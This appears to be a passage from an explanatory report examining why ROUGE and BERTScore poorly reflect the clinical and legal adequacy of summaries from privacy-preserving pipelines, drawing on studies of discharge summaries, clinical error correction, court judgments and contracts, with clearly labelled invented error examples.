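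Suppose a pipeline garbles the medicines in 5 of 100 discharge summaries, which lowers each of their similarity scores by 0.20, and the other 95 scores do not change. The average falls by only 0.01 (5 × 0.20 / 100). It would fall by the same amount if slightly different wording lowered all 100 scores by 0.01, but that would probably harm no patients, whereas the garbled medicines harm five.

The average can even stay the same. If each of the other 95 summaries gains 0.0105, perhaps because the references are anonymous too, the gains cancel the five large losses.

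Rare but serious errors occur in this kind of work. In Hughes and colleagues' comparison of 100 pairs, each model produced seven summaries with personal details that were not in the source document. One summary from the fine-tuned Llama opened with a patient's name, unit number, admission time and date of birth, apparently all invented. If a hospital filed that summary in its records, it could be attached to the wrong patient. Yet the error adds only a few words to one document, so it has little effect on the average score.

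PubMedQA shows the same effect with accuracy instead of similarity. PrivMedChat's overall accuracy of 54.6% looks mediocre, and only its separate accuracy on "no" questions, 4.6%, shows that the model almost never contradicts a claim. A doctor checking whether a treatment works needs a model that can contradict a false claim.

Reporting the important cases separately solves much of this. Albanese and colleagues tested surrogates in customer-service chats and reported accuracy on all questions and on those that depended on the replaced details. The better of their two models scored 95% and 96%, respectively, so readers can see that the average was a fair guide in that test. For discharge summaries, the equivalent would be separate scores for medicines, allergies and follow-up dates.

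### What the scores are good for

The main argument for ROUGE and BERTScore is that they require less human work. In the study by Hughes and colleagues, two doctors wrote summaries of 74 records and three readers compared 100 pairs. Software can score thousands of summaries for every model, prompt and privacy setting, and it gives the same result each time if nobody changes the settings. People do not always agree with each other or with their own earlier judgments, and language models used as judges can change when their provider updates them.

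The scores are also useful for detecting severe damage. When Llama 3.1 8B anonymised its own medical summaries, ROUGE-1 dropped from 27.7 to 14.4 and ROUGE-2 from 8.1 to 1.0. A tester who saw drops this large would know to check that combination first out of several dozen. BERTScore fell by less than four points, which is easier to overlook, so it makes sense to calculate both ROUGE and BERTScore.

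A large fall in the score can be harmless, for example if a new prompt makes the model write in full sentences, so the next step is to read some of the summaries. A hospital that updates its detection software can rescore the same 500 summaries overnight. If ROUGE-1 drops from 27 to 14, someone should read them before a doctor relies on the new version. If it drops from 27 to 26, the update probably did not badly damage the text, but the hospital still doesn't know whether the instruction to stop warfarin is in the summary.

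## Where the scores mislead about clinical adequacy

A clinical text is adequate if a doctor can safely act on it. In *Afrispeech-Dialog*, Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues (2025) had four clinicians rate summaries of simulated consultations. The clinicians checked whether each summary was clear, contained nothing invented, gave the right diagnosis and treatment plan, and included the important findings, whether positive (a fever) or negative (no cough). A discharge summary also needs the correct drugs, doses, side of the body, timing and follow-up arrangements. It can leave out most of the record, as long as no omission changes the patient's care.

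A privacy step can damage any of these. The errors in the table are invented, and each is the only difference between a 250-word discharge summary and the doctor's reference text. The last row is a harmless rewording, for comparison.

| What has to be right | How a privacy step can spoil it | Reference, then answer | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The detector takes "Crohn" for a surname and redacts it | "Crohn's disease", "[REMOVED]'s disease" | 0.996 |
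| Drug | The software masks the drug's name and the model guesses | "continue metformin", "continue gliclazide" | 0.996 |
| Dose | The software replaces every number | "prednisolone 5 mg", "prednisolone 40 mg" | 0.996 |
| Dose for the patient's age | A surrogate age makes an 83-year-old 74, and the model "corrects" her reduced dose | "apixaban 2.5 mg", "apixaban 5 mg" | 0.998 |
| Negation | Random changes to characters destroy a short word | "no allergy to penicillin", "allergy to penicillin" | 0.998 |
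| Side of the body | Random replacement picks a word of similar meaning | "left hip", "right hip" | 0.996 |
| Timing | The detector masks a weekday as a date and the model guesses | "methotrexate every Monday", "methotrexate every day" | 0.996 |
| Follow-up | The model mixes up two labels, and restoration inserts the wrong clinic | "at Hillside clinic", "at Lakeside clinic" | 0.996 |
| No harmful omission | The model skips a sentence full of labels | A 12-word warning about when to return to hospital is missing | 0.975 |
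| Nothing is wrong | None | Six words replaced by synonyms | 0.976 |

Methotrexate taken daily instead of weekly can kill, yet that summary scores higher than the harmless rewording. Only the omission scores as low.

BERTScore would barely drop either. If the wrong word has a similarity of 0.8 to the right one, the whole summary scores about 0.999. A leftover "[REMOVED]" probably lowers the score more, although it is the safer error because a doctor will notice the gap, while "prednisolone 40 mg" doesn't look odd.

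### Evidence in favour of the scores

Some scores do follow expert judgement of clinical notes. In *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023) had medically trained annotators compare model-written notes with reference notes and count what was missing, invented or wrong. The researchers then calculated how closely 21 automatic scores followed those counts on seven collections.

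The table shows results for the recall versions of ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, which were among the most dependable scores. A correlation of −1 would mean the score always falls as errors rise, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Collection | Summaries | Missing facts: ROUGE-1, BERTScore | Invented facts: ROUGE-1, BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short doctor-patient dialogues | 400 | −0.60, −0.71 | 0.02, 0.02 |
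| Radiology reports | 182 | −0.74, −0.73 | −0.22, −0.21 |
| Whole consultation notes | 54 | −0.84, −0.85 | −0.39, −0.37 |
| History sections of consultation notes | 3,397 | −0.18, −0.18 | −0.20, −0.22 |

Both scores detected missing facts well in the three smaller collections. Recall falls when a fact is missing but hardly changes when one is invented. ROUGE-1 precision correlated strongly with invented facts in the whole consultation notes (−0.73) but only weakly in the dialogues (−0.16).

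The errors that a privacy step causes are often altered facts rather than missing or invented ones. Ben Abacha and colleagues count a year, age or dose miscopied from the source as an incorrect fact, a separate category that lowers a note's factual precision. Averaged over the collections where they measured it, factual precision had a correlation of only 0.30 with ROUGE-1 recall and 0.28 with BERTScore recall.

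The last two rows of the table come from the same collection of notes but show very different correlations. Annotators wrote out and compared individual facts for the whole notes, but highlighted wrong or missing phrases for the sections, where an error that appeared twice could count twice. The way experts count errors can therefore matter as much as the choice of score. The sample of whole notes is also small, with only 54 notes.

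The note-writing models date from about 2020 and left out a lot. In the dialogue collection, their summaries averaged 15 words, compared with 36 in the references. A current model probably omits less, so the differences a score has to detect would be smaller.

The earlier study *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco et al., 2022) tested the scores against the time it takes to correct a draft, which hospitals care about directly. On its 57 mock consultations, BERTScore was among the three scores that agreed best with the human evaluation. The simplest of the three counts the character changes needed to turn one text into the other.

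### Correcting errors in clinical notes

*MEDEC* is a widely used benchmark of 3,848 clinical texts, each of which is either correct or contains one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. The model has to say whether there is an error, find the sentence and rewrite it. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025) compare the rewritten sentence with a reference using ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT, a score from a model trained to imitate human ratings. They chose these scores because all three had correlated well with human judgement of clinical texts in the 2023 results.

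One planted error is "aortic stenosis" where the reference sentence has "hypertrophic cardiomyopathy". Leaving the wrong diagnosis in place still gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.92, because 22 of the sentence's 24 words match. In another text, several models wrote "X-linked agammaglobulinemia" where the reference has "Bruton agammaglobulinemia", which is the same disease. Their otherwise identical sentence gets 0.91, slightly lower than the sentence with the wrong diagnosis.

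Two doctors did the same task on 569 of the 925 test texts.

| Who corrected the texts | Correctly judged whether there was an error | ROUGE-1 of corrections | BERTScore of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 0.225 | 0.103 |
| o1-preview | 67.5% | 0.688 | 0.710 |
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 0.386 | 0.465 |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 0.726 | 0.732 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model at spotting errors but had the lowest correction scores, partly because it added explanations. For the immune disease, it gave the right diagnosis and then several lines of reasoning, which lowered its precision. Some of its low scores were deserved. In the heart case, it left the wrong diagnosis unchanged and added a heart murmur the patient did not have. Doctor 1, who was the best of all at spotting errors, also wrote longer corrections than Doctor 2 and sometimes disagreed with the reference.

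*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) still uses the average of the same three scores. It cites an earlier system that correctly judged whether a text contained an error only 52% of the time, about as often as if it had flagged every text. Yet its corrections averaged 0.78, compared with 0.71 for the better doctor, because MEDEC leaves overlooked errors out of the correction score. A hospital that chose by this score alone might pick a tool that cannot reliably tell a correct note from a dangerous one.

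### Ranking models and checking single summaries

Recent studies that compare scores with human judgement mostly measure different things, so their results seem to contradict each other. Some test whether a score ranks whole models correctly, while others test whether it distinguishes good summaries from bad ones.

Automatic scores often agree with people's judgements of whole models. In *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), the correlation with people's judgements of Arabic medical answers, averaged for each model, was 0.80 for BERTScore and 0.98 for a language model used as a judge. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, experts rated six models that summarised patient records for radiologists. The researchers conclude that the automatic scores suit the task poorly, partly because they had no reference summaries and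 had to compare each summary with the source. Yet their published averages give a rank correlation of 0.90 between BERTScore and the experts' ratings of completeness.

However, BERTScore ranged only from 0.72 to 0.77, while average completeness ranged from 2.30 to 3.93. Two models tied at 0.77 although the experts' ratings of their redundancy differed by a full point.

Accuracy can also move in the opposite direction from the score. *MedCite* (2025) uses four settings of a medical question-answering system to argue that ROUGE-L rises with accuracy. The setting with the highest ROUGE-L was the most accurate, but one new prompt raised ROUGE-L from 17.04 to 17.34 and lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%. A pipeline that causes a small loss is likely to produce differences of about this size.

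The correlations are much lower for single summaries. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen et al., 2023), ten physicians compared summaries by GPT-4 and by medical experts, without knowing which was which, and judged which was more complete, more correct and more concise. The correlations between their judgements and the automatic scores were about 0.2.

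Similarity scores and physicians' preferences measure different things. If GPT-4's summary is much better than the expert's, its similarity to the expert's text is low. Van Veen and colleagues therefore tested whether low similarity went with a strong preference for either summary. The correlation of 0.2 means that the scores barely indicated how strongly physicians preferred one summary over the other. Even a high correlation would not have shown which summary was better.

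Other studies found similar or somewhat higher correlations. In the systematic review *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models*, ROUGE-L and BERTScore each have a correlation of about 0.40 with quality ratings of PET scan reports. The pilot study *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* found low correlations with experts' ratings, although BERTScore did better than the other scores.

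Physicians do not agree closely with each other either. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a dataset in which six radiologists had counted the clinically significant errors in the same reports. The average correlation between two radiologists ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the kind of error and how the reports were chosen. No score can be expected to match a physician's ratings much more closely than a second physician does. A correlation of 0.4 may therefore be close to the limit in some tests, but it is still too low for deciding whether one patient's letter is safe to send.

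In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, the average BERTScore was 0.64 with a standard deviation of only 0.01, although the contents of the summaries varied. The researchers could find no consistent pattern in what the model left out, and they concluded that experienced clinicians would have to judge which omissions mattered.

### Serious errors and harmless rewording

Li and colleagues also tested the scores on errors whose seriousness they knew in advance. A language model rewrote chest X-ray reports by changing one aspect at a time, such as the location or size of a finding. The change was clinically significant in half of the 400 pairs and harmless in the other half. Clinicians checked every pair.

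A significant error might turn a 3 cm mass into an 8 cm one, or "No evidence of pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) into "Pneumothorax is present". A harmless change might describe a shadow as "behind the heart on the left side" instead of using the technical term. The table gives average scores out of 100. A good metric would give significant errors low scores and harmless changes high scores.

| What changed | ROUGE-L: significant, harmless | BERTScore: significant, harmless |
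|---|---|---|
| Location, including the side of the body | 94.2, 71.9 | 99.5, 94.5 |
| Size or distance | 95.8, 71.5 | 99.1, 93.8 |
| Severity | 94.5, 61.6 | 99.2, 90.0 |
| Negation | 88.7, 46.6 | 97.7, 88.9 |
| All aspects | 87.9, 66.0 | 97.3, 93.0 |

In every row, both scores penalized harmless rewording more than dangerous errors. ROUGE-L fell sharply after harmless rewording, while BERTScore fell little for either kind of change. A report with the wrong location still scored 99.5 out of 100.

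The test's design exaggerates the reversal. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding text in the pairs with significant errors, but shortened the harmless pairs so that shared text would not inflate their scores. A harmless change in a full-length report would score much higher than 66.0. The high scores for significant errors are more realistic, because a wrong size or side in a real report also appears among many correct words.

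In a smaller test with four reports, the researchers made the errors progressively worse. Every score rose when they went from minor factual slips, which had changed more of the wording, to a single clinically significant error. The scores rose again when the report contradicted itself, such as by mentioning a misplaced catheter after stating that it had been removed. Even GREEN, a medical score that uses a language model to look for significant errors, had almost the same average on the two halves of the main test (74.3 and 74.8).

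The results cover only chest X-rays, and the errors were planted. The size and location rows matter most to a hospital testing a privacy method, because software that replaces numbers or swaps words for similar ones makes these kinds of mistakes.

### Facts that only the physician knew

Scoring a summary against a reference also treats the physician's text as correct. Van Veen and colleagues found invented information in 12% of the experts' summaries, compared with 5% of GPT-4's. The experts also misread ambiguous wording more often (9% against 6%), got more facts wrong (4% against 2%), and sometimes confused left and right in radiology reports. In one case a physician assumed that the model had made up a urinary tract infection, but the expert had made it up. Leaving out such a mistake lowers a model's similarity score, even though the omission is correct.

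A larger problem is that much of a good discharge summary is not in the notes. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) used 200 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III. A language model split each physician's discharge summary into single facts and checked whether the earlier notes supported them. It found support for 6,301 of 33,522 facts (18.8%). For summaries written from the same notes by Llama 3.3 70B and the medical model Med42, it found support for 65.4% and 63.5% of facts.

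The unsupported facts may still be correct. A discharge summary also records what should happen next, which the physician may decide on the last morning and write down for the first time in the summary. For example, she might halve a dose after the final blood test, or agree with the patient's daughter who will collect the tablets. She may also draw a conclusion that no single note states. Some facts may have been elsewhere in the record, since the models received only nine categories of notes.

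The method was also strict. It counted a fact as supported only if a single portion of the notes backed up every detail of it, so a diagnosis that the physician had pieced together from several notes could count as unsupported. A careful colleague could therefore probably justify more than 18.8% of the facts from the notes. But the judge applied the same rule to the models' summaries, so strictness alone does not explain the gap.

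Dua and colleagues measured how far each model's summary overlapped with the physician's, separately for supported and unsupported facts. Each overlap is

matching facts ÷ (facts in the physician's summary + facts in the model's summary − matching facts).

For Llama, the average overlap was 0.255 on supported facts and 0.030 on unsupported ones. The next table shows how closely ROUGE-L followed each kind of overlap across patients.

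| Model | Correlation of ROUGE-L with overlap on supported facts | Correlation with overlap on unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Med42 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

ROUGE-L was therefore a poor measure of how well a model had found the information in its input. It mostly tracked how much the model happened to reproduce content that it could not have read, perhaps because such content makes up four fifths of the physician's text. BERTScore showed the same pattern for Llama, but for Med42 it did not clearly track either kind of content more closely.

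This matters for privacy methods because altering the notes can only damage information that the notes contain. A hospital wants to protect the overlap on supported facts, but ROUGE-L barely tracks it. Dua and colleagues did not test altered notes, though, and their correlations compare different patients. A score might track the damage better when it compares two summaries of the same patient, one from the original notes and one from the altered notes. This comparison also avoids unsupported reference facts, because the model writes both summaries.

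### A false diagnosis that left the scores unchanged

In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) made this kind of before-and-after comparison to study diagnostic overcall, which means documenting a diagnosis as a possibility when the record does not support it. For example, a doctor may write, only because the patient keeps asking, that a cancer is unlikely to have returned, and note-writing software may misread this as a possibility under investigation.

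The researchers used 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, with one language model to alter the records and others to read them.

1. The first model rephrased a passage in a patient's notes without changing its content. This was the control version.
2. It then added a diagnosis that was absent from the record, worded as possible or suspected. The typical addition was 16 words long.
3. A second model, Gemma 4 26B, wrote the hospital-course section of the discharge summary from each version.
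4. A judge model checked whether the added diagnosis appeared in either summary, and the researchers scored both summaries against the physician's text.

Some of the added diagnoses often occur together with the patient's main illness (related) and others rarely do (unrelated).

| Effect of the false diagnosis | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that picked it up | 24.6% | 16.1% |
| Change in ROUGE-L, in points out of 100 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
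| Change in BERTScore, in points out of 100 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Change in a judge model's accuracy rating, from 1 to 5 | −0.12 | −0.07 |

About a quarter of the summaries repeated a related diagnosis that nobody had made, but the two similarity scores and the judge model's overall accuracy rating did not change by more than chance would explain. The judge easily found the false diagnoses when the researchers specified which one to look for.

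A rough calculation shows why the average hardly moved. Suppose a summary and its reference have 300 words each, with 75 in the longest common subsequence, so ROUGE-L is 25.0. Adding five words about a false diagnosis lowers it to 24.8. If a quarter of the summaries contain those words, the average falls by 0.05 points, well within the study's margin of error of about 0.2.

The rate at which false diagnoses spread is less certain than the scores' failure to reflect them. It ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses across five other models. It also fell to 10.2% for Gemma when a different model wrote the additions, apparently mainly because those additions were shorter. A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the judge model on 22, but considered only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five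 of them were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

A privacy tool can introduce the same kind of error. If it replaces a real condition with an invented one and the restoration step misses the replacement, the family doctor receives a false diagnosis, but the summary's ROUGE-L and BERTScore may be almost the same as a correct summary's.

The scores did fall when the damage was spread throughout the text. In another experiment, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci inserted model-written summaries into the notes until the summaries made up a quarter of the record. ROUGE-L was 0.66 points lower than with records padded with the same amount of copied human text, and the share of claims in the answer that the physician's text supported was 3.7 points lower. ROUGE-L fell for all seven models that read the records.

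When the inserted text instead reworded the copied notes and kept every finding, ROUGE-L changed by at most 0.07 points. This is mildly encouraging for privacy methods that paraphrase a record, although these paraphrases did not have to hide anything.

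## Where the scores mislead about legal adequacy

A legal summary or answer is adequate if a lawyer could properly advise a client based on it. The syllabus, the official summary of a US Supreme Court opinion, has to give the facts, the history of the case in the lower courts, the legal question and the answer. In *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (Datta, Goswami and colleagues, 2026), a law graduate rated summaries of Indian judgments on how well they covered the facts, the arguments, the statutes and precedents cited, the reasoning and the ruling. A contract summary has to state correctly who owes what to whom, by when, and under what conditions.

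The errors in the table are invented and concern a dispute between Orrin Pumps, which sold faulty pumps, and Castell Water, which bought them. Both companies are in Leeds.

| What has to be right | How a privacy step can spoil it | Reference, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| The parties | The software gives a company and its parent one label | "Castell Water rejected the pumps", "Castell Holdings rejected the pumps" |
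| Holding or argument | The detector masks the title "Judge" along with the name, so judge and barrister look alike | "Castell argued that the clause was void", "the court held that the clause was void" |
| Conditions and exceptions | The model skips a proviso full of labels | "Orrin must pay unless Castell refuses an inspection", "Orrin must pay" |
| "May" or "shall" | The software puts the text in lower case, the detector masks "may" as a month and the model guesses | "Castell may return the pumps", "Castell shall return the pumps" |
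| Amounts | The model mixes up the labels for the liability cap and the price | "a cap of £250,000", "a cap of £1,400,000" |
| Dates | The software generalises the date of the breach | "sue by 14 June 2027", "sue during 2027" |
| Jurisdiction | A surrogate city is in another legal system | "Castell has six years to sue", "Castell has five years to sue" |
| Citations | The detector takes the parties to a precedent for private people | "Hadley v Baxendale", "Harlow v Bexley" |

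In a summary of 300 words, any one of these errors would leave ROUGE-1 above 0.99.

### How a hidden detail changes the legal answer

Suppose the contract lets Castell Water reject the pumps, but the letter of rejection came from its parent company, Castell Holdings. Orrin may argue that the letter had no effect because the wrong company sent it. If the software replaces both names with [COMPANY-2], the letter appears to come from the buyer. The model then can't detect an issue that may decide the case, and restoring the names afterwards doesn't fix the omission.

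The surrogate city leads the model to apply the wrong limitation period, the time a party has to bring a claim. Orrin broke the contract on 14 June 2021, and the contract does not name a governing law. English law usually allows six years from the breach, so Castell has until June 2027. The software changes Leeds to Glasgow. Scots law usually allows five years, so a model given the altered file in December 2026 answers that the claim expired in June. The software then restores Leeds in the answer, and Castell's solicitor reads that the claim is out of time when it has six months left.

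Generalising the date to "2021" hides the deadline, since the period could then end on any day in 2027. A solicitor who relied on that answer might sue in the autumn, months too late.

Shifting every date in a file by the same number of days preserves the intervals between them, but whether a claim is out of time also depends on today's date. If the software moves the breach back 200 days, to 26 November 2020, the six-year limitation period appears to end on 26 November 2026, which is 200 days too early. To correct for this, the software would have to give the model a date for "today" that is also shifted back 200 days.

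### The near-universal use of ROUGE

Akter, Çano and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization*, reviewed 123 papers and found that more than 95% of the relevant ones used ROUGE. They conclude that no existing score should be trusted blindly, and they call for a shared collection of human-rated legal summaries that researchers could use to check the scores. They also report that programs trained on one country's legal documents often do poorly on another's. A good score on US opinions is therefore weak evidence that a program will summarize English contracts well.

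ROUGE scores differed from legal experts' ratings even before the current models. In *Legal Case Document Summarization* (2022), two law graduates and a senior law academic rated summaries that seven programs produced of five Indian judgments. Programs trained on example summaries had higher ROUGE scores, but the experts' ratings did not show the same advantage.

### Guiding principles of German judgments

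Germany's Federal Court of Justice often publishes a judgment with guiding principles, a few sentences that state the points of law it decided. In *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation*, Steffes, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write these principles. They trained a second version on judgments with tags marking statutes, court decisions and other legal entities, and used LexRank, an older program that copied two sentences from each judgment, for comparison.

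Five legal professionals, all co-authors of the study, assessed the results for 60 judgments without knowing which system had written which text. Three of them read each text and answered seven yes-or-no questions:

- whether it is intelligible
- whether the German is correct, including the legal terms
- whether it contains only what is necessary
- whether it covers every legal point in the court's own version
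- whether it covers at least three quarters of them
- whether the legal reasoning is free of errors
- whether it is better than the court's version

The table gives the share of texts that passed by majority vote on three of the questions. The scores are averages over all 762 test judgments.

| System | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Only necessary content | Three quarters of the points | No error in legal reasoning |
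|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexRank | 0.260 | 0.646 | 2% | 17% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.300 | 0.672 | 23% | 32% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned model with tags | 0.305 | 0.675 | 20% | 42% | 80% |

The scores rise from the first row to the last, while the number of legally correct texts falls from 51 to 48, a drop that could easily be chance. But the scores did not reveal that about one text in five contained a legal error. Steffes and colleagues give the example of a text that states an obligation flawlessly but assigns it to the wrong party.

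The scores had low to medium correlations with the questions on completeness and necessary content, which is what ROUGE and BERTScore can be expected to measure. No correlation was reported for correctness. The true error rate is probably higher than the one in the table, because the reviewers disregarded errors in passages with no counterpart in the court's version. The models also cited judgments and legal literature that do not exist, and in one text these citations were the only fault.

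LexRank copies the court's own words, but 15% of its texts were also incorrect. Steffes and colleagues think that sentences that are correct in their original context can mislead when placed side by side. When models paraphrased, they sometimes replaced an established legal term with an everyday synonym. In ordinary German, for instance, people use *Besitz* (possession) and *Eigentum* (ownership) almost interchangeably, but a tenant has only the first. BERTScore would probably treat the two as close matches.

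Lawyers do not always agree on what counts as a legal error. In an earlier trial on 100 judgments, the reviewers' agreement on that question was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some wording could be read either correctly or incorrectly, and the reviewers knew some areas of law better than others.

### US Supreme Court opinions

In *CASESUMM*, Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025) paid second- and third-year law students to read Supreme Court opinions and rank five summaries of each, without being told the source of each summary. The summaries were the official syllabus, one from the commercial service Westlaw, one from the public website Oyez, one by GPT-4 Turbo, and one by Mistral 7B, a small open model fine-tuned on syllabuses. The students completed 57 readings of 33 cases.

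The fine-tuned Mistral had the best scores when measured against the syllabus. Its ROUGE-2 was 23.0 out of 100, compared with 19.2 for GPT-4, and its BERTScore was 65.1, compared with 64.6. But the students most often preferred GPT-4, especially for clarity. They reported ten factual errors in Mistral's summaries, and about a fifth of those summaries had at least one. GPT-4's summaries were about as accurate as the syllabus.

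One of Mistral's summaries turned the precedent Sherbert v. Verner into "Sherbert v. Velelline" and gave the wrong volume and page. Another incorrectly described a federal trial court as striking down the Texas death penalty scheme, when that court had rejected all of the prisoner's arguments. GPT-4's errors were subtler. In summarizing a case about a protester's flag, it wrote that the Court had rejected the state's interest in preserving the flag as a national symbol. The Court had only assumed, for the sake of argument, that the interest was valid, and decided for the protester anyway. A lawyer who cited the case for that supposed holding would be wrong, although nearly every word in the summary's sentence appears in the opinion.

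The next table shows how closely the scores' rankings of the summaries followed the students' rankings.

| What the students ranked | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes what is relevant | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Leaves out what is irrelevant | −0.11 | −0.26 | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Legal style | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

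Length probably explains part of this pattern. The syllabuses averaged 750 words, Mistral's summaries 447, GPT-4's 321 and Westlaw's 142. A longer summary can include more relevant and irrelevant points, and it shares more words with a long reference. The study does not report a correlation between the scores and the number of factual errors, which a lawyer would care about most.

A language model used as a judge did no better overall. Its rankings followed the students' more closely on clarity (up to 0.28) but less closely than ROUGE on relevant content. The syllabus was also an imperfect reference, because the students ranked it above the two models' summaries only on factual accuracy. The students were not practising lawyers, and the sample was small enough that modest differences between summaries could have gone undetected.

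### Patents and the case for exact wording

*A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports higher correlations, of 0.6 to 0.8 for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. The study used 30 patents on communication and streaming technology, though it presents them as legal documents. The raters were master's students in computing and engineering, so the results do not show whether a patent lawyer could rely on the summaries.

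None of those correlations, which compare the average scores of only five models, was statistically significant. A correlation of 0.8 means that ROUGE and the students ranked nine of the ten pairs of models in the same order. Two random rankings would agree or disagree at least that strongly about 8% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. With five models, a positive correlation can reach that threshold only if the two rankings match exactly. The correlations for BERTScore were lower, at 0.2 to 0.4.

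ROUGE-1 and the students' accuracy ratings disagreed only on the order of the top two models. The researchers had no reference summaries, so they compared each summary with the patent itself. This favored XLNet, which mostly copied phrases from the patent and had a ROUGE-1 of 0.52, against 0.43 for GPT-3.5. The students rated XLNet 2.9 out of 5 for accuracy and GPT-3.5 4.4. The gap in overall quality was wider, at 2.5 for XLNet and 4.5 for GPT-3.5.

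*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same patents and six other collections. The patent correlations for ROUGE and BERTScore were still not significant. On long government reports, BERTScore had a correlation of −0.46 with experts' ratings of both accuracy and coverage, so the models it ranked higher tended to rank lower with the experts. If the researchers used the official BERTScore package, it would have compared only the opening of each report, which may be part of the reason.

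They nevertheless defend word matching for patents and other legal texts because a substituted term can change the scope of a claim. The concern is sound. One of the models did replace RIBS, an abbreviation for a way of synchronising radio equipment, with "bribs". But ROUGE does not distinguish a changed legal term from a change in phrasing. Take the reference "The buyer may reject the pumps within 14 days". The answer "The buyer shall reject the pumps within 14 days" turns a right into a duty, but scores 0.89 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. "Within 14 days, the buyer is entitled to reject the pumps" means the same as the reference and scores 0.80 and 0.50. Checking for particular terms, such as "may", "shall", "unless" and the contract's defined terms, would detect changes in legal meaning better than counting all shared words.

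### A legal encoder for BERTScore

An encoder trained on legal text might catch legal distinctions that a general encoder misses. Datta and colleagues introduced InLegal-BERTScore, which calculates BERTScore with InLegalBERT, an encoder trained on Indian court judgments and statutes. They used it to test whether extra training on legal documents improves a model's summaries, not to test the score itself. They do not report how the score correlates with lawyers' ratings, or the ordinary BERTScore for the same English summaries, so their results cannot show that the legal encoder agrees more closely with lawyers.

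The other measurements give some reason for doubt. One is the share of names in a summary, such as those of people, courts and places, that also appear in the judgment. The table compares two models with and without the extra legal training.

| Model | InLegal-BERTScore | ROUGE-2 | Names that appear in the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 69.0 | 30.5 | 65% |
| T5 with legal training | 69.4 | 32.7 | 84% |
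| Gemma 2 | 67.2 | 28.2 | 47% |
| Gemma 2 with legal training | 70.3 | 32.0 | 48% |

The extra training removed more than half of T5's unsupported names, which had included a "Supreme Court of Bombay" that does not exist. T5's InLegal-BERTScore rose by only 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Gemma 2's score rose by 3.1 points, though its share of unsupported names hardly changed. The counts are rough because they depend on the software that finds the names.

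The law graduate rated Gemma's English summaries of ten judgments. With the extra training, the average rating for coverage of important information rose from 3.0 to 4.5 out of 5, and the average for factual consistency rose from 3.5 to 4.0. InLegal-BERTScore and ROUGE-2 both rose too. One pair of models, one reader and ten judgments are too few to show which score follows a lawyer's view more closely.

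A legal encoder may also share the weakness of a clinical one, because "shall" and "may" occur in similar sentences in statutes and contracts.

### Lawyers' judgements of answers from sanitised files

Few studies have had lawyers judge answers that a model produced from sanitised files. CON-QA comes closest, but its legal experts did not rate any answers from unaltered contracts. No lawyer rated LegalGuardian's answers. Lack of expert time is one obstacle, and it led Datta and colleagues to limit their review to ten judgments.

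Work on altered court documents has relied on automatic measures instead. *Fill-in-the-Blanks* replaced every marked personal detail in 306 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, about 51 per judgment. Small language models that run on an ordinary computer proposed the replacements, and the researchers also tried random words for comparison. A program trained to summarise legal text then summarised the original and altered judgments, and the researchers used ROUGE to compare the summaries.

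Random replacement words scored 0.42 on ROUGE-1. The best model-based method scored only 0.45, and another scored 0.40. The researchers concluded that the comparison was not sensitive enough to judge replacements. They then checked replacements by hand in ten news articles, each in English and Swedish. About 30% of the replacements from the better model were acceptable, compared with about 16% of random words of the right grammatical type.

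The faults the researchers marked included replacements that merged two people or organisations into one and replacements that contradicted the rest of the story. In a court file, the first fault would repeat the Castell problem. The researchers did not check the court judgments by hand for either fault, and no lawyer read the summaries.

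## How to test whether a pipeline is good enough for clinical or legal use

A tester has to check facts to learn whether a discharge summary tells Ruth Lindqvist's doctor to stop the warfarin. Checking each claim in the summary against the record exposes invented and altered facts. The tester can also find omissions by checking whether the summary includes each important fact from the record.

### Checking each claim against the record

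*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) automates the first kind of check for the part of a discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. A language model splits the text into individual statements. For each one, software retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the patient's notes, and the model labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. One summary stated that a patient was put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The nurses' notes showed that the tube was for a procedure, so the model labelled the statement as not supported.

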